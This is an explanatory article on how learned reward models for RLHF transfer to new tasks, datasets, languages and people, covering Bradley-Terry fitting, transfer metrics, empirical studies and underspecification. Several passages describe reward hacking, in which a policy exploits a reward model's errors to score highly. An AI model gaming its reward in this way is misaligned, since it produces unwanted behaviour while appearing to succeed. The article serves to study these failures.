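# How learned reward models transfer to new tasks and people, and how much the result depends on the model's form

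## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to transfer one?

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgments, that gives a numerical score to a response, an action or an outcome. Developers build one when they want an AI system to do something that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as answering a question helpfully. They ask people to judge a limited number of examples, fit the function to those judgments, and then use it in place of the people. Each judgment usually records which of two options a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made reward models common, a second model, called the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

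A reward model's source is the task, dataset, environment or population that supplied its comparisons, and its target is the one where it is used. Transferring the model means using it on a target that differs from the source. The two nearly always differ at least a little, because the model is needed to score responses that people have not already compared.

### Why comparisons, and how few there are

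Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximize, and for simple tasks a designer can write the formula for it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker that is rewarded for staying upright and moving forward and penalized for effort. A careless formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly through behavior the designer didn't want. Designers have no such formula for how tactful an answer is. They can instead pay people to write example answers for the system to imitate, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that these are expensive and that tone, safety and creativity have no single correct version to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

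However, each comparison carries little information. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, which was more current, much longer and more cautious, but the record doesn't show which of these differences mattered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns against treating annotators' labels as ground truth, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure and may reward length, or confidence in a wrong answer.

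Comparisons are also few relative to the number of answers a reward model might have to score. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the size of some well-known collections. The reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each, which makes 6 to 36 closely related pairs per prompt. Tülu 3, a later open model, used about a million preference pairs. By comparison, the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes allows more than 10^510 strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but training alone requires many scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a batch size of 8,192 for its general reinforcement learning stage, so 120 updates would require nearly a million scores.

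### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The model sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

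The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. A function used this way is called a link function, and the logistic is one of several options.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big),$$

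and the training program minimizes its average. Suppose the model scores $A$ one point above $B$. If the person did choose $A$, the loss is 0.31; if the person chose $B$, it is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also calls the model deliberately minimal: nobody who uses it has to believe that human values are a single number or that choices are exactly logistic.

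In practice the function $r$ is a language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number, typically a weighted sum of the network's internal features at the last token (Liu and colleagues count 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B). They then usually train the entire network on the comparisons. For robots and games, the same formula applies to short clips of behavior. *RENEW* (2026) states it for pairs of clips, with a label of 0.5 when the person has no preference.

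Only differences enter the formula, and this limits what a score can mean. Add a constant $c$ to both scores and it cancels:

$$\sigma\big((r(x,A)+c) - (r(x,B)+c)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big).$$

Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference between the scores affects the prediction. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. A recipe scoring 5 and a piece of tax advice scoring 3 therefore don't show that the recipe is the better answer. This isn't a problem for a developer who wants the best of several answers to one prompt, but it is for one who discards every answer below a fixed cutoff across all prompts, because the same score can mean different quality on different prompts. Doubling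 every score, however, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, so the scale of the scores does carry information about how consistently people choose.

### What reward models are used for, and how widely in 2026

The simplest use is reranking: generate $n$ responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest, a procedure known as best-of-$n$. Filtering works the same way one step earlier, when developers keep only high-scoring responses as training data for another model. Reward models also serve in evaluation, as a cheap substitute for human raters. The most demanding use is reinforcement learning, where the policy $\pi$ changes so as to maximize

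$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without this penalty, the policy can exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

Learned reward models no longer dominate training as they did when ChatGPT appeared. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer or run the tests. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, because a program returns the same score every time, while a learned model has errors that the policy can exploit. It also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes training that uses both methods, sending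 each sample either to a verifier or to a reward model.

The learned part has also changed form, and many laboratories now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores and ranks them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with a fixed reference answer, using a judge fitted to preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss above. *GLM-5* (2026) combines hand-written rules with both learned scorers and generative judges. *DeepSeek-V4* departs furthest from the earlier design by dropping scalar reward models altogether. The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria), and its developers report needing only a minimal set of human annotations. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues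 (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, also explore rubrics as a reward signal for tasks without a checkable answer.

So the plain scalar model is used less than before, but these recipes still rely on learned judgment for unchecked work. If anything, the newer designs depend more on transfer, because a judge that has seen a handful of annotations has to generalize further from them than one fitted to a million pairs.

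### Four kinds of transfer

The most familiar kind of transfer is to new tasks or inputs. A model trained on comparisons of chat replies may be used to score computer code, legal summaries or answers in another language. How well it transfers depends partly on how the preferred and rejected responses in its training data differed. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected response was obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about refusal or format but nothing about subtle truthfulness. Such a model could perform very well on its source data and still be of little use for choosing between two polished answers.

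An environment's dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action, can also change. For example, people comparing clips of a robot on a dry floor might favor those in which it leans forward, because leaning helps it make progress there. The fitted reward model then gives leaning a high score. On ice, leaning makes the robot fall. People still want the robot to make progress, but the model's high score for leaning was based on what leaning does on a dry floor. Lambert observes that this problem does not arise in standard RLHF for language models, where a prompt comes from a dataset, the policy writes one response, and the episode ends. It does arise for robots, games, and language-model agents that take many steps in a row.

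Transferring a reward model to new people means using a model trained on one group's comparisons to score responses for another group. The comparisons may come from a few dozen contractors, whoever the users are.

Finally, developers apply the reward model to the outputs of a policy trained on it. Here the model itself causes the difference between source and target, because the policy moves toward whatever scores well, including responses that the model overrates. If 100 responses are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top-scoring response is still overrated by about 2.5 on average. Good results on the source don't prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a judge of creative writing that agrees with held-out votes on 79% of story pairs, but notes that this establishes agreement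 with people only on the source pairs, not on what a policy writes after optimization.

### A change in the cases or a change in the judgments

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target. It has two forms, which need to be diagnosed differently. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, distinguish a change in which cases occur from a change in the outcomes for a given case. For a reward model, a case is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the response a person prefers.

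If only the cases change, say from mostly cooking questions to mostly tax questions, the same function could be right for both source and target. Errors on the target then come from fitting it to too few comparisons or giving it the wrong form. If the judgments change, no single function can be right for both. Suppose 80% of source annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but only 40% of target users do. A model that fits the source perfectly will rank that pair the opposite way from 60% of target users, and more source data will only reinforce that ranking.

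New tasks and policy outputs mainly change the cases to be judged, while new people mainly change the judgments, though they also tend to ask different questions. New dynamics can change both, because a person who judges a clip by its expected outcome will judge the same clip differently when that outcome changes. The distinction also depends on the model's input. If the input includes a description of the user, a change of people becomes a change of cases, which a single function can in principle handle.

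### Measuring transfer

The standard measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred option higher. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), for instance, reports it on five public benchmarks. Random guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree. If they split 80 to 20 on every pair, no model can exceed 80%. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, so a model with badly exaggerated probabilities can be as accurate as a well-calibrated one.

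Andrews and colleagues devised three more measures, originally for models of how people value lotteries. All three start from an average loss, which can be the log loss above or the fraction of pairs the model misranks.

- Transfer error is the average loss on the target of a model fitted to the source.
- Normalized transfer error divides this by the lowest error that any model in a chosen set achieves when fitted to the target itself.
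- Transfer deterioration divides it by the error of the same kind of model fitted to the target.

Suppose a firm fits a reward model to comparisons of cooking answers, then tests it on two targets: 200 comparisons of tax answers and 200 of poems. For each target, the firm also fits two new models to separate comparisons from that target. One has the same design as the original, and the other has a larger design that turns out to be the best available.

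| | Tax answers | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs, cooking model | 140 | 120 |
| Correct pairs, same design fitted to the target | 160 | 124 |
| Correct pairs, best model fitted to the target | 170 | 128 |
| Pairwise accuracy of the cooking model | 70% | 60% |
| Transfer error | 60/200 = 0.30 | 80/200 = 0.40 |
| Normalized transfer error | 0.30/0.15 = 2.0 | 0.40/0.36 = 1.11 |
| Transfer deterioration | 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 | 0.40/0.38 = 1.05 |

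New comparisons would be worth paying for on tax answers, where the cooking model makes 50% more errors than a model of the same design fitted to tax answers. The cooking model is less accurate on poems than on tax answers, but refitting on poems would gain the firm almost nothing, because even models fitted to poems get more than a third of the pairs wrong.

Unlike the original definitions, the example uses separate comparisons for fitting and testing. Andrews and colleagues compute the denominators on the same sample they use for fitting, which is reasonable for an economic model with a few parameters. But a large neural network can memorize 200 comparisons, which would push the denominator toward zero and the ratio toward infinity.

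Error is harder to predict when a policy is trained on the reward model. Andrews and colleagues forecast the error in a new domain from the errors in old ones, assuming that all the domains are independent draws from a common pool. Training a policy breaks that assumption because it pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons collected before training may therefore be of very little use for estimating the reward model's error on the trained policy's outputs.

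## How well do reward models judge tasks, datasets and languages they were not trained on?

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) tested reward models with 8 billion parameters on new datasets with the same stated purpose as their training data. On average, these models misranked about five more pairs in every hundred than models fitted to the new datasets. The differences ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points of accuracy to a gain of 7, and other kinds of shift produced an even wider spread.

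### Other datasets with the same purpose

Le and colleagues used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the others in the same group, without further training. The tables give the pairwise accuracy (in percent) of Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the datasets' original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
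|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Comparing scores down a column isolates the loss from transfer because the test set is fixed, while scores along a row also vary with each test set's difficulty and label noise. The HelpSteer3 model falls from 79.3% on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.3 points. But even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there, so roughly 6.7 points of the drop come from the target being harder or having noisier labels, and 11.6 from the transfer.

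Helpfulness transferred much worse than harmlessness. Averaged over these models and their Qwen3-8B counterparts, transferred models scored 8.4 points below a model fitted to the target for helpfulness and 2.0 points below for harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was small partly because models trained on RAIL or Anthropic Harmless beat the PKU-SafeRLHF model on its own dataset. In the opposite direction, the PKU-SafeRLHF model scored 10 points below the RAIL model on RAIL, so no single measure of how similar two datasets are could predict both results.

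The helpfulness datasets differ in both their examples and how people or models judged them. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, people simply chose between two responses for Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences.

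### Labels from a weaker model, and anchoring

The study's main purpose was to test weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise systems whose work they can't reliably judge. Le and colleagues split each training set in half. A teacher (Llama with 1B parameters or Qwen with 1.7B) learned from the original labels in one half and labelled the other half. An 8B student then learned from the teacher's labels.

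They report four measures of the student's gain:

- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same subtraction on a target.
- The net transfer score starts from the out-of-distribution gain and subtracts any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the source.
- Performance gap recovered divides the raw gain by the difference between the teacher and an 8B model trained on original labels.

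For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the teacher scored 74.0% on the source and 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while an ordinary student scored 75.7% and 54.4%. The student gained 1.7 points on the source and 1.5 out of distribution, and recovered 32% of the gap. The absolute accuracies matter because, despite these gains, the student is barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The percentage recovered can also mislead when the gap is tiny. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap was 0.08 points, so a student that gained 0.82 points recovered about 1,000% of it.

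With a method called SEAM, in which the large model writes rationales and the small one chooses the labels, the student gained 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.7 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.7.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one narrow dataset overwrites general features that the language model already had. Their remedy, anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalizes the student for drifting away from it. For each response the loss becomes

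$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{orig}}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the student's final-layer representation of the response's token $t$, $h_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the frozen copy's, $d$ is the length of these vectors and $T$ is the number of tokens. The penalty is small ($\lambda = 10^{-4}$), and stronger ones generally did worse. In one representative run anchoring added about 14% to training time. It adds nothing afterwards, because the copy is no longer needed.

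Anchoring raised the HelpSteer3 student's score on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, level with the model trained on original labels. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of raw gain, out-of-distribution gain and net score. The anchored HelpSteer3 student also picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary student and 25% for guessing.

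However, most of the transfer loss remained. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students scored 6.37 points below a model fitted to the target, anchored students 5.45 points below, and models trained on original labels 5.22 points below. Anchoring thus removed most of the loss caused by weak labels, which was about one point, but not the much larger loss caused by changing datasets. In some cases anchoring failed outright. The anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its small teacher's 59.4%. The 8B model trained on original labels also scored below that teacher, at 58.4%, so the 8B models' greater size did not help here.

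### Other languages

Translating a comparison usually doesn't change which answer is better, so a new language mainly changes the cases a reward model has to judge. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled 86,000 English comparisons and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained 3B Llama and Qwen reward models on each language version, then tested them on translations of RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

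The English-trained models had the higher average in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. In Korean, for example, the English-trained Llama model scored 71.6% and the Korean-trained one 67.3%. The Chinese results varied much more by type of task. The English-trained Llama model led by 27 points on reasoning but scored only 54.7% on ordinary chat, against 68.7% for the Chinese-trained model, so the average would mislead someone choosing a reward model for a Chinese chat assistant.

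The test also favors English, because the other models learned from machine translations, which can garble code and mathematics. It shows that original English comparisons work better than translated ones. Comparisons written and judged by Korean speakers might work better than either. Hong and colleagues explain the result by their finding that English training changed the base model's representations least, which resembles the reasoning behind anchoring.

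Accuracy falls outside English, even where training on English data is the best choice. Hong and colleagues tested four existing judges, including GPT-4o, and all scored 15 to 21 points lower in Chinese than in English. One of them, ArmoRM-8B, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual reward models, still describes existing reward models as worse outside English.

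In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model for one language could improve a policy that writes in another. For summarization they used human ratings in six languages and a 3.7B base model, and for dialogue they used comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian. They applied each reward model to each language, using best-of-n for both tasks and also reinforcement learning for summarization. For the best language pairs, human judges preferred the resulting outputs to those of the same policy without a reward model in more than 70% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement.

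Wu and colleagues also compared reusing a reward model directly with training a new one on translated data. Across the 30 summarization pairs, best-of-n outputs chosen with the reused model beat the original policy's 58.8% of the time, as judged by a large language model, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on translations. A reward model from another language sometimes beat one from the policy's own. The researchers attribute this to quirks a reward model learns from its own language, such as higher scores for particular words, which a policy writing in another language can rarely exploit. The direct evidence for this is thin, since a simple model based only on word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they didn't.

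These reward models were not especially accurate. The dialogue models sometimes did worse than a rule that chose by length alone, though human annotators also often disagree on such pairs. For summarization, the accuracy ranking of the source languages barely predicted which would improve a policy most (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). Pairwise accuracy on the target can therefore be a poor guide to how much a reward model will improve a policy, at least when all the reward models are mediocre.

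Both 2024 studies used languages with plenty of text online. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama-based reward models, with 8B and 3B parameters, on three preference datasets translated into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. Accuracy averaged 52.7% across the 24 combinations of model, dataset and language, and was between 45% and 55% in 18 of them. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, the 8B model ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, compared with −3.64 for the safe one).

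Ghosal and colleagues then added rated examples from related, better-documented languages before each test question. A retriever trained on good and bad responses in the target language chose the examples. Accuracy rose to between 58% and 78%, though the method still needed some labelled data in the target language. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, learn a starting point from several other languages, then adapt it with as few as 100 comparisons in the target language. Their win rates improved on the baselines by up to 33.4%.

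A similar limit appears when developers train policies directly. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found strong transfer among widely used languages but weaker transfer to Swahili and Telugu. It also found that English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen models, for example, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese.

### Other subjects

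Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Their training labels record whether a step is correct, not which of two options someone preferred. Most of these models were trained on mathematics, so the question of how well they transfer to other tasks applies to them too.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested process reward models on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the process reward model's scores weighted each solution's vote for its answer. The table shows how many points weighting by Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, one of the best open models at the time, added over a plain majority vote.

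| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 2.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 0.2 |

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on solutions from all the subjects. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics-trained model. This suggests that the smaller gain wasn't due to too few of the 16 solutions being right. They also checked that the new model hadn't simply learned the format of the questions. Training on a mixture of subjects worked better than training on the same number of mathematics examples, even for mathematics.

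*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) gives results for a 7B version of the Qwen scorer on MR-Ben, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. It scored 55.5 in mathematics, 39.5 in chemistry, 36.4 in physics, 23.5 in medicine, 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic. (The scores are F1, an average of two success rates that is high only if both are high.)

Computer code is an exception. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 72B process reward models on either mathematics or code and used them to choose among four or eight candidate programs. They made twelve comparisons, using three program-writing models on four benchmarks. The mathematics-trained reward model did better in eight, tied in two and did worse in two. When a 7B model wrote the programs for LiveCodeBench, the mathematics-trained reward model scored 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for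 the code-trained one and 15.6% for majority voting. The code-trained reward model may be a weak baseline, though, because a language model wrote its labels, while humans wrote some of the mathematics labels.

*RL of Thoughts* (2025) also reports successful transfer. It used a mathematics-trained scorer to train a "navigator" that steers another model's reasoning. With this navigator, a 7B Qwen model scored 44.6% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 79.0% on StrategyQA (everyday multi-step reasoning). With a reward model that scored only final outcomes, the figures were 41.5% and 73.9%. This evidence is indirect because the navigator itself accounts for part of the improvement.

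One explanation for the overall pattern is that mathematics and code both follow rules that a scorer can check, while errors in law or biology are often wrong facts, which a scorer that has learned only to follow derivations would miss. However, this doesn't explain the low score for logic. It also doesn't explain why, in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic examples of symbolic reasoning raised a model's F1 on mathematics from 4.1 to only 19.2. Evidently, training on one rule-based subject doesn't always transfer well to another.

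### Harder problems

If reward models trained on easy problems could judge hard ones, people would only need to label work they can check. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained 7B policies and process reward models on levels 1 to 3, then used the reward models in reinforcement learning on problems of every level. The best policy solved 34.0% of the whole test set, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels.

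Most of that improvement was on easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, with a program checking the final answers, reached 15.3% on levels 4 and 5. The test contains about 260 problems at those levels, so the reward model accounts for about two more correct answers.

Reranking gave better results. Sun and colleagues found that votes weighted by reward scores beat plain majority votes by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. They also trained a 34B reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to choose among 16 candidate programs. This solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the policy wrote a single program by always taking the most likely next token. The share of competition problems solved rose from 1 in 100 to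 3 in 100.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found something similar for language models that answer questions themselves. Training on easy data gave 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard data, though there were signs that the benefit declined when the gap in difficulty was large.

Later tests show that process reward models perform much worse on harder mathematics. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that Skywork-PRM-1.5B scored 59.0 at finding errors in solutions to grade-school problems and 19.2 on olympiad-level ones. Solutions to hard problems are harder for any model to check, even one trained on them, so not all of the drop comes from transfer. The paper's own 1.5B model, trained only on MATH, did better than Skywork's on the two hardest sets.

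### Which shifts cost most

Some of these results can be compared using transfer deterioration. A value below 1 means the transferred model judged the target better than the model fitted to that target did. All the models in the table are Llama models, with 3B parameters for the language rows and 8B for the others.

| Source and target | Error after transfer | Error of model fitted to target | Deterioration |
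|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.5% | 10.7% | 0.33 |
| English to Chinese, all categories | 29.8% | 34.4% | 0.87 |
| HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful | 39.0% | 27.4% | 1.43 |
| English to Chinese, chat only | 45.3% | 31.3% | 1.45 |
| Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3 | 32.2% | 20.7% | 1.56 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL | 18.8% | 8.9% | 2.10 |

Reward models lost little performance by this measure when moved between widely used languages, although the translated training data made the fitted models easier to beat. They also lost little when moved from mathematics to code. They lost more when moved to another helpfulness dataset in the same language, probably because the annotators were rewarding different things.

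The table omits the low-resource languages because Ghosal and colleagues had no reward model fitted to them. The same model given retrieved examples is a rough substitute. On safety comparisons in Santali, the 8B model made 1.75 times as many errors without the examples as with them, and its unaided accuracy of 44% was worse than guessing. When scorers trained on mathematics are used in law or history, the weighted vote is about as accurate as a plain majority vote, so using the scorer does little harm but is hardly worthwhile.

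## Why do reward models that agree on the training data disagree elsewhere?

Many different reward models can fit the same set of comparisons. If the accurate answer is always the longer one in the source data, a model that rewards accuracy and a model that rewards length will predict people's choices equally well, so those data can't show which quality people were choosing. The two models will disagree on target data where short accurate answers are compared with long wrong ones.

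### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a reward model scores answers on accuracy ($a$) and length ($\ell$), each of which is either 0 or 1:

$$r = w_a\, a + w_\ell\, \ell.$$

In every source comparison, one answer is accurate and long and the other is wrong and short, so the gap between their scores is always $w_a + w_\ell$. If people choose the accurate answer 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when this sum is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well.

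| Weights (accuracy, length) | Source: chance of choosing long accurate over short wrong | Target: chance of choosing short accurate over long wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Weights of 3 and −2 fit just as well and give 0.99 on the target. A million more comparisons of the same type wouldn't narrow the range, and testing on held-out source comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem.

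Training still ends at one particular pair of weights. The usual method, gradient descent, changes both weights by the same amount on each of these comparisons, because the two features always differ together. The difference between the weights therefore never changes. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (0.4, −0.4) ends at (0.9, 0.1). So the model's prediction on the target depends on its starting weights.

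Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, produced a milder version of this problem with real text. They used UltraFeedback answers rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled each pair by a fixed formula (a quarter truthfulness, three quarters instruction-following) and selected training pairs so that the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. Then they tested the reward models on new answers, some with the same correlation and some with a negative one.

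| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation lowered scores by 1.7 points on familiar data and 6.7 points on the reversed data. The correlation doesn't explain the whole gap, since models trained on uncorrelated ratings also did 4.8 points worse on the reversed data. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the 0.6 column is close to the situation of a developer who uses the dataset unaltered.

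In another experiment, the reward model's input included a label for the annotator's aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the most extreme training set, annotators aiming for helpfulness judged only ordinary requests, and those aiming for harmlessness judged only attempts to provoke harmful replies. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar swapped the requests between the two aims, accuracy was just below 55% for all three architectures they tried.

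### How to measure what the comparisons cover

Real reward models have thousands of features, so nobody can check them pair by pair. For a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi$, there is a general calculation. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. The covariance of these differences is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

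Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights $\hat w$ relative to the true weights $w^*$. Their result implies that for a new pair with feature difference $z$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|z^{\top}(\hat w - w^*)\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}\;\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

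where $k$ is the number of features and $C$ depends on how large the scores can be. The last factor shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The factor $\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$ depends on the new pair, and it is large when the source comparisons seldom differed in the way that this pair does.

Suppose that 2% of the source comparisons in the two-feature example set a short accurate answer against a long wrong one. Then

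$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.96\\ 0.96 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The quantity $\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$ is about 1 for the common type of pair, $z=(1,1)$, and about 7 for the rare type, $z=(1,-1)$. With 1,000 comparisons and true weights of (1, 0), the correct prediction is 0.73 for both types. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.76 for common pairs and from 0.50 to 0.88 for rare ones. The interval for rare pairs is wider because only 20 of the 1,000 comparisons bear on them.

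If no comparison covers a direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the data put no limit on the error. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that comparisons can identify only those directions of the weights that change score differences. Variety across a dataset therefore isn't enough. A collection with thousands of long answers and thousands of short ones carries almost no information about how people value length if the two answers in each pair are about equally long. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people next about the pair with the largest $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$. For a neural network the calculation is only approximate, because training changes the features as well as their weights.

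Poor coverage does more damage when a policy is optimized for the highest score. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. If an option rarely appears in the data, a single chance win can give it the highest fitted score. On the same problem, a pessimistic rule, which judges each policy by the lowest value compatible with the data, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This rule requires good coverage of the best option but not of all the others.

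*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) simulates a choice among three options, where the worst option also has the most uncertain score. A policy that used the estimated scores without adjusting for their uncertainty did worse than choosing at random in 39% of 1,000 simulations.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its general name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the source. It then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, even if another would have worked on the target.

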